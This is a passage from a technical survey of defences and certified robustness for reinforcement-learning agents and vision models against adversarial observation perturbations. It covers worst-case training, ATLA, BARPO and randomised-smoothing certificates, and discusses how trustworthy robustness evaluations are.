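$$Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in A(s')}Q_{\text{wc}}(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $A(s')$ contains the actions that an allowed perturbation could make the policy take in the next state. The program computes this set from bounds on the network's output, so it needs no episodes run under attack. The policy then learns to prefer actions with high values under both critics.

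For the robot choosing a route, the ordinary critic assigns a value of 10 to both the correct action and the wrong action, Y. The worst-case critic assigns Y a value of 0 because the attacker can mislead the robot on the bridge, so WocaR-RL discourages the agent from choosing Y.

Oikarinen and colleagues report that RADIAL needs 2 to 10 times less compute than the SA methods. Andam and colleagues did not find this advantage in their tests on small networks for walking robots, where all the methods used similar tools to bound the network's output. Training took 2.2 hours with the SA penalty, 2.4 with RADIAL and 2.5 with WocaR-RL.

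### Training the agent and the attacker in turn

A penalty makes the network less sensitive, but a policy can be fragile even without a neural network, as the grid world with traps showed. Zhang and colleagues therefore returned to training under attack in 2021, this time with an attacker that learns. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), repeats two steps:

1. Hold the attacker fixed, run the agent on altered observations, and update the agent to raise its return.
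2. Hold the agent fixed, run more episodes, and update the attacker to lower that return, as in SA-RL.

In each round, ATLA collects one batch of episodes for the agent and another for the attacker, so it needs about twice as many environment steps as ordinary training with the same number of agent updates. The attacker starts untrained and improves along with the agent, which may be why learning does not collapse.

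The researchers also gave some agents a memory, because past observations can help an agent work out its true state. The table shows each agent's nominal return and its lowest return under six kinds of attack. For each method, the researchers trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
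| Under a critic attack | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 5,241 / 447 | 3,469 / −672 |
| SA penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA with memory and SA penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

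According to the paper's text, plain ATLA beat the SA penalty in Hopper and Walker2d, but in the paper's table it did worse in all four tasks. Memory alone did not help much either, since the Ant agent with memory and no defence fell to a return of −513 under attack. Combining ATLA, memory and the SA penalty produced the most robust agent in all four tasks. In Ant, which has 111 readings, adding the penalty raised the return under attack from 716 to 3,765, so making the network less sensitive seems to matter most when the attacker can alter many readings.

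In Hopper, agents trained with the SA penalty but no learned attacker were less robust than the best ATLA agents at every penalty weight the researchers tried, and the largest weight cut the nominal return to 1,436.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

Choosing the weight usually means training many agents with different values. Andam and colleagues instead let the weight change during training. They maximise the return $J(\pi)$ while requiring the worst attack to cost no more than a set share $\eta$ of the current policy's return:

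$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|.$$

Here $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the policy under its worst attack, and $\pi_k$ is the policy before the current update. Nobody can compute the loss on the left exactly during training, so an estimate $C$ based on the bound on lost return takes its place. After each batch of episodes, the program updates the weight $\lambda$ with a small step size $\nu$:

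$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\nu\,(C-\eta\,|J(\pi_k)|)\big).$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises while the estimated loss is above the limit and falls once it is below. An ordinary penalty is the special case in which $\lambda$ is fixed.

The share $\eta$ does not guarantee a limit on the real loss. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 20\%$, the bound would meet the limit only if the average change in the action probabilities were at most 0.001. If training never reaches that point, the weight keeps rising. The researchers also omit one term of the bound and replace the largest possible reward with the largest one seen in the current batch.

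They trained agents with the SA penalty, RADIAL and WocaR-RL, with combinations of these, and with a constrained version of each. Constrained WocaR-RL requires that the worst-case return not fall between updates. The table gives the nominal return and the lowest return in a sweep of more than 2,000 attackers.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 2.2 hours |
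| SA, constrained | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 | 2.5 hours |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 | 2.4 hours |
| RADIAL with SA penalty | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 | 2.5 hours |
| RADIAL, constrained | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 | 3.0 hours |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 | 2.5 hours |
| WocaR-RL with SA penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 | 2.8 hours |
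| WocaR-RL, constrained | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 | 3.2 hours |

Compared with the fixed SA penalty, the constrained version raised the return under attack from 3,796 to 4,802 in HalfCheetah and from 401 to 3,866 in Walker2d. In Hopper, it lowered the return under attack from 1,129 to 1,074, a drop far smaller than the variation between episodes, but it cut the return without an attack by 36%.

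The gain in Walker2d is partly due to an unusually poor baseline. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 agent, trained with the fixed SA penalty, kept a return of 2,908 under attack in the same task with the same budget, although it faced fewer attackers. The constrained method also still needs tuning, since its results come from limits of 50% in HalfCheetah, 20% in Hopper and 10% in Walker2d. With a 50% limit in Walker2d, the return under Robust Sarsa alone was 1,679 instead of 4,858.

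Adding a fixed SA penalty to RADIAL or WocaR-RL raised the return under attack in every task. Andam and colleagues explain this by bounding the return lost with each method. Each bound contains the method's own loss plus the change in action probabilities, so minimising the loss alone leaves that change uncontrolled. The PPO version of WocaR-RL already includes a term similar to the penalty, so WocaR-RL without the penalty differs slightly from the method in common use.

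### Does robustness have to cost nominal return?

The ring of three states showed that there may be no policy that is best in every state under attack, which suggests a conflict between robustness and nominal return. Li and colleagues argue in their December 2025 paper that the conflict disappears under the reasonable restriction that the attacker may show only observations that call for the same best action as the true state. The policy that is best without an attack then still chooses correctly under attack, so robustness does not require giving up nominal return.

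This argument depends on how often the restriction holds. It holds for a car in the middle of a wide lane, which should drive straight even if its observed position is slightly wrong. But if a small shift in position decides whether the car should brake, the restriction rules out the attack that matters. For a walking robot, the best joint forces probably change a little with almost every change in the readings, so few perturbations meet the restriction exactly. Li and colleagues' experiments nevertheless use walking robots and the usual limits on each reading.

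In those experiments, training directly for the highest return under the strongest attack was costly. The table again gives nominal and lowest attacked returns.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Against the strongest attack | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
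| SA penalty | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Li and colleagues attribute poor results from robust training to the search for a policy rather than to the training objective. Training improves a policy in small steps and can stop at one that no small change would improve, even if a much better policy exists. Training against the strongest attacker makes this more likely, because the attacker sharply lowers the return of fragile policies that lie between a mediocre robust policy and a better one. In an example with two states and two actions, training got stuck at a poor solution from about a third of the starting policies.

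BARPO trains a policy against an attacker that only tries to change the action probabilities as much as possible, and adds the ordinary training objective to keep the nominal return (the return without an attack) high. Training can reach good policies in more ways against this milder attacker. BARPO's nominal return was higher than the undefended agent's in Hopper and Walker2d, but 4% lower in HalfCheetah and 7% lower in Ant.

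The large losses from training against the strongest attack are therefore avoidable. However, BARPO's agents still lost between 34% and 64% of their return under the worst attack, so the results do not show that an agent can have both full nominal return and full robustness. The fixed SA penalty also reduced nominal return only slightly here, although in the 2021 tests it had cut it from 7,117 to 3,632 in HalfCheetah. The loss of nominal return from robust training seems to depend as much on the training setup as on the method.

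### Keeping the task solvable

BARPO weakens the attacker by changing its objective, whereas Schott and colleagues vary the attack's strength from state to state. An agent on open ground can recover from a large perturbation, but on a narrow bridge even a small one may be fatal.

They call an attack $\alpha$-reward-preserving if an agent adapted to it could still recover at least a share $\alpha$ of the difference between the worst-case and nominal values:

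$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a) \ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big(Q_{\text{nominal}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big).$$

If an action is worth 10 without an attack and 2 under the worst attack, an attack with $\alpha = 0.6$ must keep a value of at least $2+0.6\times 8=6.8$ achievable.

The choice of $\alpha$ also affects which route the agent learns to take. If the attack lowers the agent's value as much as possible, the agent prefers a safer route when the gain in the worst case is more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss without an attack. Suppose a detour lowers the score by 1 point without an attack and raises it by 2 in the worst case. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the gain has to exceed 1.5, so the agent takes the detour. With $\alpha = 0.8$, it has to exceed 4, so the agent stays on the riskier route.

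In practice, nobody knows the best policy against every attack, so the method uses a slowly updated copy of the agent instead. A critic learns how the copy's return depends on the size of the perturbation. At each step, the program tries 40 sizes and finds the largest one that the critic predicts will preserve enough reward. It then draws a size at random, usually below this limit but occasionally above it, so that the critic also learns about stronger attacks. An ordinary gradient attack determines the direction of the perturbation.

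Schott and colleagues applied this method to a HalfCheetah agent that had already learned to run, and trained it for another 30 million steps. Agents trained with a constant perturbation size did well mainly against attacks of that size. Training with random sizes gave broader protection, but training with reward-preserving attacks at $\alpha = 0.6$ gave higher returns across the tested sizes and without an attack. These results come from one task with three training runs per setting, and the main tests use the same kind of gradient attack as the training. They also do not show that the method would have prevented the collapse in Hopper, because that agent had to learn from scratch under attack.

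### Detecting and cleaning altered observations

A system can also try to detect or correct an altered observation before the policy acts on it. A detector predicts the next observation from earlier observations and actions, and raises an alarm if the actual one differs too much from the prediction. A denoiser passes a corrected observation to the policy.

Suppose a robot moves forward one metre per step and an attacker adds 0.5 metres to its observed position. A simple denoiser averages the predicted and observed positions. If the previous estimate was correct, this halves the error to 0.25 metres. But the next prediction starts from this wrong estimate, so if the attacker keeps adding 0.5 metres, the error grows to 0.375 metres, then 0.44, and approaches 0.5. The denoiser removes most of a perturbation that changes direction at random, but almost none of one that stays constant.

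Detectors have a similar weakness, because an attacker can increase the shift slowly enough to stay below the alarm threshold. *Illusory Attacks* describes attacks that no test on the observations alone can detect. Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal steps will raise about ten false alarms in an episode of 1,000 steps.

Detecting an attack also helps only if the system has a safe response. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier method in which a master agent looks for signs of an attacker and switches between several policies. Such a switch has to happen quickly. When Wu and colleagues switched a robot under a patch attack to a more robust policy, a delay of a few action chunks removed much of the benefit.

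An attacker who knows about the detector or denoiser can account for it when choosing the perturbation. A tester should therefore attack the complete system, including the memory the detector or denoiser keeps from earlier steps. Altering only the policy's input and then checking whether the denoiser removes the change would make the defence look stronger than it is.

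## Proving bounds on what an attacker can do

A defence that withstands one attack may still be weak, because a better attack may do far more damage, as PA-AD did to the robustly trained Ant agent. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can do more than a stated amount of damage. If the strongest known attack lowers an agent's return from 10 to 6, and a certificate guarantees a return of at least 4, the worst case lies between 4 and 6.

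### Bounding the network's outputs

One way to get a certificate is to pass ranges of values through the network layer by layer, as RADIAL does during training. If the lowest possible value of the chosen action is above the highest possible value of every other action, no allowed observation can change the choice.

These ranges are usually wider than they need to be. Suppose a network computes $u = s$ and $v = 2s$ from an observation $s$ and returns $v - u$, which equals $s$. If $s$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so does the output. But the ranges for $u$ and $v$ are 0.5 to 1.5 and 1 to 3, and subtracting them as if they were unrelated gives −0.5 to 2.5. Errors like this build up from layer to layer. More precise methods track how the numbers depend on one another, which takes more computation.

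An agent can also use the bounds to choose its actions. CARRL (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2020) picks the action with the highest guaranteed value. If one action has an estimated value of 10 but a lower bound of 4, and another has an estimated value of 8 and a lower bound of 7, CARRL picks the second. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) points out that the guarantee applies only to the network's estimates, which may differ from the rewards the agent earns.

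Network size is the main obstacle to formal verification. According to Massena and colleagues, verification time usually grows with the square of the number of neurons and layers, and the segmentation networks in even the leading verification competitions have fewer than a million parameters.

### Adding noise and averaging

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. This avoids analysing the network, but the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original one.

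Let the noise be normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every input value, and let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy of $x$ gets the label $y$. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that if an attacker moves $x$ by a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of $y$ is still at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \varepsilon/\sigma\big),$$

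where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $z$. The label therefore holds as long as this exceeds one half, which means

$$\varepsilon < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $p = 0.9$, the certified radius is $1.28\sigma$. The noisy copies form a cloud around $x$. In the worst case, the 10% of copies with other labels lie beyond a flat boundary that is $1.28\sigma$ from the centre and at right angles to the attacker's push. A push of $1.28\sigma$ moves the centre of the cloud onto the boundary, so only half of the copies still get the label $y$.

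Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the tester classifies many noisy copies and uses a lower confidence bound on $p$. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is only 0.993, which limits the radius to about $2.5\sigma$. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to $3.8\sigma$. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the classifier less accurate and may lower $p$. Training on noisy inputs reduces these effects.

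A certificate with a seemingly large Euclidean radius may not cover small changes spread across many input values. An attacker who changes each of an Atari agent's 28,224 input values by one brightness level (1/255) moves the input by a Euclidean distance of $168/255$, or about 0.66. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 would not cover this attack.

### Certifying a single action

Smoothing works for the average of any bounded function, not just for the probability of a label, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, use this to certify the actions of DQN agents. They average each action-value over noisy observations and rescale the averages so that 0 is the lowest value the network can output and 1 is the highest. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the rescaled averages of the best and second-best actions, the agent's choice cannot change as long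 as the attacker moves the observation by less than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\Big).$$

*Position* (2025) gives the same formula for classifiers, with confidence bounds on the two highest label probabilities in place of $q_1$ and $q_2$.

Suppose the network's values lie between 0 and 10, and the two best actions have average values of 8 and 5. Then $q_1 = 0.8$, $q_2 = 0.5$ and $r = 0.42\sigma$. If the tester knew only that the values lie between 0 and 20, the radius would be half as large. Wu and colleagues estimate the range from a large sample of states and clip any output outside it. The proof therefore holds even if the estimate is poor, though a poor estimate may change the agent's behaviour.

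Researchers certified agents from nine training methods in Pong, Freeway, a driving task and CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole. RADIAL gave the largest certified radii in Freeway. In Pong, the certified radius rose and fell periodically, so the same agent was much easier to certify in some states than in others.

### From actions to the return

If no attack within the budget can change the agent's action in any state it might reach, the return cannot change either. But this argument fails if even one action is uncertified, because the agent may then enter states that the certificate does not cover.

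Suppose the robot's choice to turn left in the hall has a certified radius of 0.2. Against an attacker with a budget of 0.1, it reaches the dock and earns 10. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 may be able to send it to the ledge, and what happens next depends on the radius there, which the hall's certificate doesn't cover. If that radius is 0.5, the robot always walks back, and the worst the attacker can do is send it back and forth forever, for a return of 0. If the radius is 0.2, the attacker may get it into the pit, for a return of −9.

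*CROP* includes a search that starts from the first state, follows every action that the attacker might be able to cause, certifies the actions in each new state, and keeps the lowest return it finds. This gives an absolute lower bound on the return, but the number of paths can grow very fast. If the attacker can choose between two actions at each of 20 steps, there are more than a million paths. The search is practical mainly for short episodes or small budgets, where few actions can change.

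Smoothing the return itself avoids the search. The agent adds fresh noise to each observation, and the tester runs many episodes and records how often the return reaches a threshold. The tester cannot simply treat all the noise in an episode as one long input and apply the classifier formula, because the attacker can watch the agent's actions, which depend on the earlier noise, and adjust later perturbations.

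Suppose an agent receives one noisy number at each of two steps and turns left if the first is positive. An attacker shifts the second number only after seeing the agent turn left. This moves half of the distribution of noisy observations. The proof for classifiers does not apply here because it assumes that the attack moves the whole distribution in one direction.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the formula holds anyway. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random, because at least one fixed set of its random choices does as much harm as the mixture. They then show that adapting cannot push the guarantee below its value for a very simple attacker, one who spends the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. Against this attacker the cloud does move as a whole. If the return reaches a threshold $c$ with probability $p$ when nobody interferes, then under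 attack

$$\Pr[\text{return} \ge c] \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big), \qquad \sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B.$$

The attacker may divide the budget $B$ between the steps of an episode in any way. The agent does not have to be robust at every step. In Pong, for example, its actions may change while the ball is far from the paddle. The bound cannot be tightened without further information, because Kumar and colleagues construct an environment and a policy for which an attacker reaches it.

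For example, suppose a robot under noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ reaches a dock worth 10 in 95% of episodes and earns nothing in the rest, so its mean return is 9.5. Against an attack with budget $B = 0.2$, it still reaches the dock at least 74% of the time, which guarantees a mean return of at least 7.4. With $B = 0.4$, the guarantee drops to 3.6.

*CROP* also has a simpler bound on the mean. If the attacker can move each observation by up to $\varepsilon$ over $H$ steps, and returns lie between $J_{\min}$ and $J_{\max}$, the mean return falls by at most

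$$\frac{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\sqrt{H}.$$

For the same robot, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 100 steps, the simple bound allows a loss of 4.0 and guarantees a mean return of 5.5. The probability formula, with $B = 0.01 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.1$, guarantees 8.7. Wu and colleagues recognise that the simple bound is loose, so they also certify percentiles of the return, which gives tighter results. They define the smoothed return for a fixed list of perturbations, so covering an attacker who adapts to the noise requires the extra argument that Kumar and colleagues supply.

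Policy smoothing adds almost no computation while the agent acts, because each step needs only one noisy observation, but the agent has to perform well despite the noise. Kumar and colleagues tested it on Pong, Freeway, CartPole and Mountain Car. In Pong and CartPole, the return they could guarantee against any attacker within the budget was higher than what undefended agents earned under one practical attack.

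But the budgets are small compared with those in most attack studies. Changing every input of an Atari agent by 1/255 for 1,000 steps uses a total budget of about 21. Certifying the robot above against that budget would require a $\sigma$ of about 13, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1.

### Certifying a return that takes risk into account

A guaranteed mean return can hide rare disasters, just as a measured one can. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that gives bad episodes more weight:

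$$U_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

where $G$ is the return. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $U_\beta$ approaches the ordinary mean. A robot that earns 10 in 95% of episodes and −9 in the rest has a mean return of 9.05. With $\beta = -0.2$, its risk-sensitive return is only 4.2, the same as if it earned 4.2 every time.

An attack changes the probabilities of whole episodes, and finding the worst change directly is too hard. Li and colleagues follow ReCePS, a 2024 method for the mean return, and search all probability distributions within a certain distance of the unattacked one. This set is larger than the set an attack can produce but easier to handle, and its worst case is at least as bad as the real one, so the result is still a valid lower bound. The search reduces to a convex problem with two unknowns, which standard software can solve using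 returns from sampled episodes. The bounds hold with 99% confidence.

The derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' proof suggests that this is the worst case for a bound of this kind, but Li and colleagues assume it is rather than proving it for their own measure.

They tested the method on Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine that wears out. For each task, they trained agents with different values of $\beta$, then computed certificates for budgets of up to 1. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher guaranteed returns than agents trained to maximize mean return, even when the certificate was for the mean. In Lunar Lander, the guarantee improved as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and got worse at −0.8.

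In the machine example, a repair costs 2 before a breakdown and 5 afterwards. A cautious agent repairs the machine earlier, so a small error in the wear it observes is less likely to change its decision. An agent that is too cautious pays for unnecessary repairs.

The noise level limits the return these certificates can guarantee at larger budgets. In Lunar Lander, the noise had a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.05. An attacker who moves the first observation by $\varepsilon$ can change the distribution of noisy observations by a total variation distance of $2\Phi(\varepsilon/2\sigma) - 1$. This is 0.38 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$, 0.68 for 0.1 and 0.997 for 0.3. At 0.3, the certificate must cover almost any outcome, so the guaranteed return must be close to the worst possible. Li and colleagues report the clearest advantage for cautious agents at larger budgets, but in Lunar Lander the certificate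 guarantees very little over much of that range.

### Certifying many outputs together

A tagger or a segmentation network makes many predictions from one input, and the attacker has to choose a single altered input for all of them. Suppose an attacker may alter three pixels of an image, and that breaking label A takes two changes on the left while breaking label B takes two on the right. Certifying each label separately guarantees neither, because the attacker can break either one with three changes. But breaking both takes four changes, so at least one label must survive.

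The difference lies in the order of two operations. If $f_n(x)$ is the prediction for part $n$, then

$$\min_{x'} \sum_n \mathbf{1}\big[f_n(x') = f_n(x)\big] \;\ge\; \sum_n \min_{x'} \mathbf{1}\big[f_n(x') = f_n(x)\big].$$

On the right-hand side, the attacker may use a different altered input against each prediction. A collective certificate gives a lower bound on the left-hand side, where the attacker must use the same altered input against all predictions.

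Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, describe the first certificate of this kind. It covers graph neural networks, which label each node of a graph using the node's own features and those of nodes a few links away. The tester starts with an ordinary certificate for each node, which gives the smallest number of changes $p_n$ that might break its label. A program then distributes the attacker's changes over the graph so that as many labels as possible might break. Let $b_m$ be the number of changes at node $m$, let $N(n)$ be the nodes that can influence node $n$, and let $t_n$ be 1 if the label of node $n$ holds and 0 otherwise. The program solves

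$$\min_{b,t} \sum_n t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{m \in N(n)} b_m \ge (1-t_n)\,p_n, \qquad \sum_m b_m \le r.$$

Solving this exactly can take a long time, so the program may let $t_n$ and $b_m$ take fractional values. In the example with two labels, this relaxed version guarantees that at least 0.5 labels survive. The number of surviving labels must be whole, so the guarantee is again at least one.

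On Citeseer, a standard graph dataset, the collective certificate raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351. It reuses the single-node certificates without changing the model, so it reduces accuracy no further than they already do. The gain depends on predictions having separate neighbourhoods. If both labels in the example relied on the same middle pixels, altering two of those pixels could change both labels, and the collective certificate would provide no guarantee.

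### Using different noise for each region

Many networks have no strict neighbourhoods. A BERT tagger reads the whole sentence, and each pixel's label in a segmented image may depend on the whole picture, even if nearby pixels matter most. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, by Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), extends the collective certificate to such models. To label one region of an image, the method adds little noise to that region and more noise to distant ones. If $\sigma_d$ is the noise in input value $d$ and $q$ is the probability of the leading label, the label holds as long as

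$$\sum_d \frac{(x'_d - x_d)^2}{\sigma_d^2} < \big(\Phi^{-1}(q)\big)^2.$$

Suppose the label on the left uses noise of 0.2 on the left and 1.0 on the right, the label on the right uses the reverse, and $q = 0.9$ for both. An attacker who concentrates on one side may break the label there with a change of size 0.26. To break both labels, the attacker must alter both sides, with a total change of size at least 0.36. For any attack between these two sizes, at least one label holds.

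Schuchardt and colleagues compared the method with SegCertify (2021), which uses the same noise everywhere and certifies each pixel separately. On 100 images from PASCAL VOC, certifying pixels separately with localised noise gave no guarantees beyond an attack size of 0.45. Combining the same certificates extended the limit to 1.15. One setting of localised smoothing also had a mean IoU 6.1 points higher than a SegCertify setting with about the same average certified radius (0.25 compared with 0.24).

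These comparisons gave both methods 10,240 noisy copies per pixel. With 15 regions, localised smoothing has to process 15 sets of copies, or 153,600 images in total. When SegCertify was also allowed 153,600 copies, it was better over most of the range, and localised smoothing was better only for some of the more accurate models. Localised smoothing did better on Citeseer, where it improved accuracy by more than 7 points in some cases despite using fewer copies per prediction.

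### When outputs have only a distance between them

A face detector outputs a box rather than a set of labels that each stay the same or change under attack. The distance between two boxes can be measured, for instance as one minus their IoU, and *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) guarantees that this distance stays small.

One method runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and looks for the smallest ball in the output space that contains at least half of the results. The centre of this ball is the smoothed output. Suppose that, for every input the attacker can choose, a ball of radius $R$ around the original centre contains more than half of the results. The smallest ball for the attacked input then has a radius of at most $R$ and contains at least half of the same results, so the two balls share at least one result. That result is within $R$ of each centre, so the centres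 are at most $2R$ apart.

The tester finds $R$ by working backwards through the smoothing formula. For the ball to contain at least half of the results under an attack of size $\varepsilon$, it must contain at least $\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$ of them without an attack. This share is 84% when $\varepsilon = \sigma$ and 98% when $\varepsilon = 2\sigma$. Finding the exact centre is often too hard, so Kumar and Goldstein use the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which loosens the guaranteed bound from $2R$ to $3R$.

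For a face detector, they certified attacks of size 0.1 to 0.5 with noise half as large. The median certified distance over fifty images stayed below 0.2, so for at least half of the images, the boxes before and after an attack overlap by at least 80%. The guarantee may be weaker for the rest. The smoothed boxes were nearly the same as the originals. Each image took one to three minutes on a single graphics card.

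The method requires little more than a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The number of word edits between two transcripts is such a distance, so the method could in principle certify a speech recogniser, although Kumar and Goldstein tested only boxes and images. Some measures satisfy the inequality only approximately, which weakens the guarantee, from $3R$ to $10R$ for a measure of how similar two images look to people. The certificate limits only how much the output changes, so an output that was already wrong may stay wrong.

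On segmentation, centre smoothing did worse than both SegCertify and localised smoothing in Schuchardt and colleagues' tests.

### Fast certificates for segmentation

Smoothing a large segmented image is a statistical problem as well as a computational one, because each pixel needs its own certificate. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image needs about a million certificates, and if each had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, about a thousand would be wrong on average. SegCertify therefore limits the chance of even one error in the whole image, and leaves pixels unlabeled when the evidence is too weak.

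Massena and colleagues' method, from December 2025, needs no sampling. They build a network in which no layer can stretch distances beyond a fixed factor, so that a change of size $\varepsilon$ in the image changes all the scores together by at most $L\varepsilon$. If a pixel's best class leads the next by a margin $m$, an attacker has to change the image by at least

$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

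to change that pixel's label. The limit on the scores applies to the image as a whole, so the squares of these radii add up. An attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon$ can change a set of pixels only if the sum of their $R^2$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$.

Suppose four correctly labelled pixels have radii of 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.2, and the budget is 0.1. If each pixel is certified separately, only the last one is safe. The squares of the first three radii add up to 0.0125, which is more than the squared budget of 0.01, so the attacker can change the labels of at most two pixels. For a real image, the program sorts the pixels by radius and, starting with the smallest, counts how many fit within the budget. The result is still pessimistic because it assumes the attacker can divide the change in scores freely among the pixels.

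The table compares the method with SegCertify on Cityscapes. Certified accuracy is the share of pixels that are sure to keep their correct label, and pixels without a label count as errors.

| Attack size | Method | Runs of the network per image | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Fast method | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 s |
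| 0.17 | Fast method | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 s |

The fast method is about 600 times faster, but SegCertify certifies more pixels with enough noisy copies. Going from 60 runs to 120 adds only three seconds, so there is little reason to stop SegCertify at 60. Localised smoothing took 1,204 seconds per image on the same dataset. The fast method also restricts the choice of network, because the standard attention layers used in transformers have no fixed limit on how much they stretch distances.

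Both attack sizes in the table are very small for such a large image. A change of size 0.17, spread evenly over the three colour values of every pixel, changes each value by about a fortieth of one brightness level. An attack that changes every value by 8/255, a common budget in attacks on segmentation, has a size of about 56, more than 300 times as large.

Massena and colleagues also certified a network that marks polyps in images from inside the bowel. For attacks of size 0.1, they could guarantee only that the network misses at most 61% of the polyp pixels. For attacks of size 0.3, the figure was 87%.

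### Certificates against patches

These Euclidean certificates are little use against a printed patch, which can change the pixels it covers by any amount. For example, turning a 50-by-50-pixel black square white is a change of Euclidean size 87. A patch certificate instead relies on the patch covering only a small area.

A common approach is to classify several parts of the image separately and take a vote. Suppose a model predicts a label from each of ten vertical strips. A patch narrower than a strip can touch at most two strips and so change at most two votes. A label that wins eight votes to two would still win by at least six to four, so it can be certified. A label that wins seven to three gets no certificate because the patch could force a tie. The method loses accuracy because each vote uses only a tenth of the image.

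Schuchardt and colleagues mention a 2022 certificate by Yatsura and colleagues for segmentation under patch attacks. It certifies each pixel independently, so its bound is loose in the same way as in the example with labels A and B. If one pixel is vulnerable only to a patch on the left and another only to a patch on the right, the certificate counts both as lost, although a single patch cannot be in both places.

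## Judging whether a robustness result can be trusted

Most robustness claims rest on attacks rather than certificates. An attack gives only an upper limit on the worst-case return, so mistakes in a test tend to make the agent look too robust. The attack may be weak or badly tuned, it may not account for the defence, or the defence may have spoiled the gradients the attack uses. Reporting a lucky training run, or the agent that scored best on the test, also makes robustness look higher than it is.

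### A sweep of 2,328 attackers

Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD all train a network before they attack, so their strength depends on settings such as the learning rate. In their September 2026 study of constrained training, Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each method they tested in each task: 1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with SA-RL and 432 with Robust Sarsa. They give 30, 50 and 216 as examples of the number of attackers in earlier work.

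The paper describes each attacker as a different setting, but its appendix lists only 776 settings, apparently with three random starts each. The search took about 1,382 CPU-hours per method and task, or 58 days on a single core. Eight methods in three tasks therefore took about 33,168 CPU-hours, not counting the tests the researchers used to choose which agents to report.

In the 2020 paper that introduced the fixed SA penalty, the better of two Walker2d agents trained with it earned a return of 2,468 under the strongest attack. In the 2026 sweep, with the same budget, an agent trained with the penalty earned only 401.

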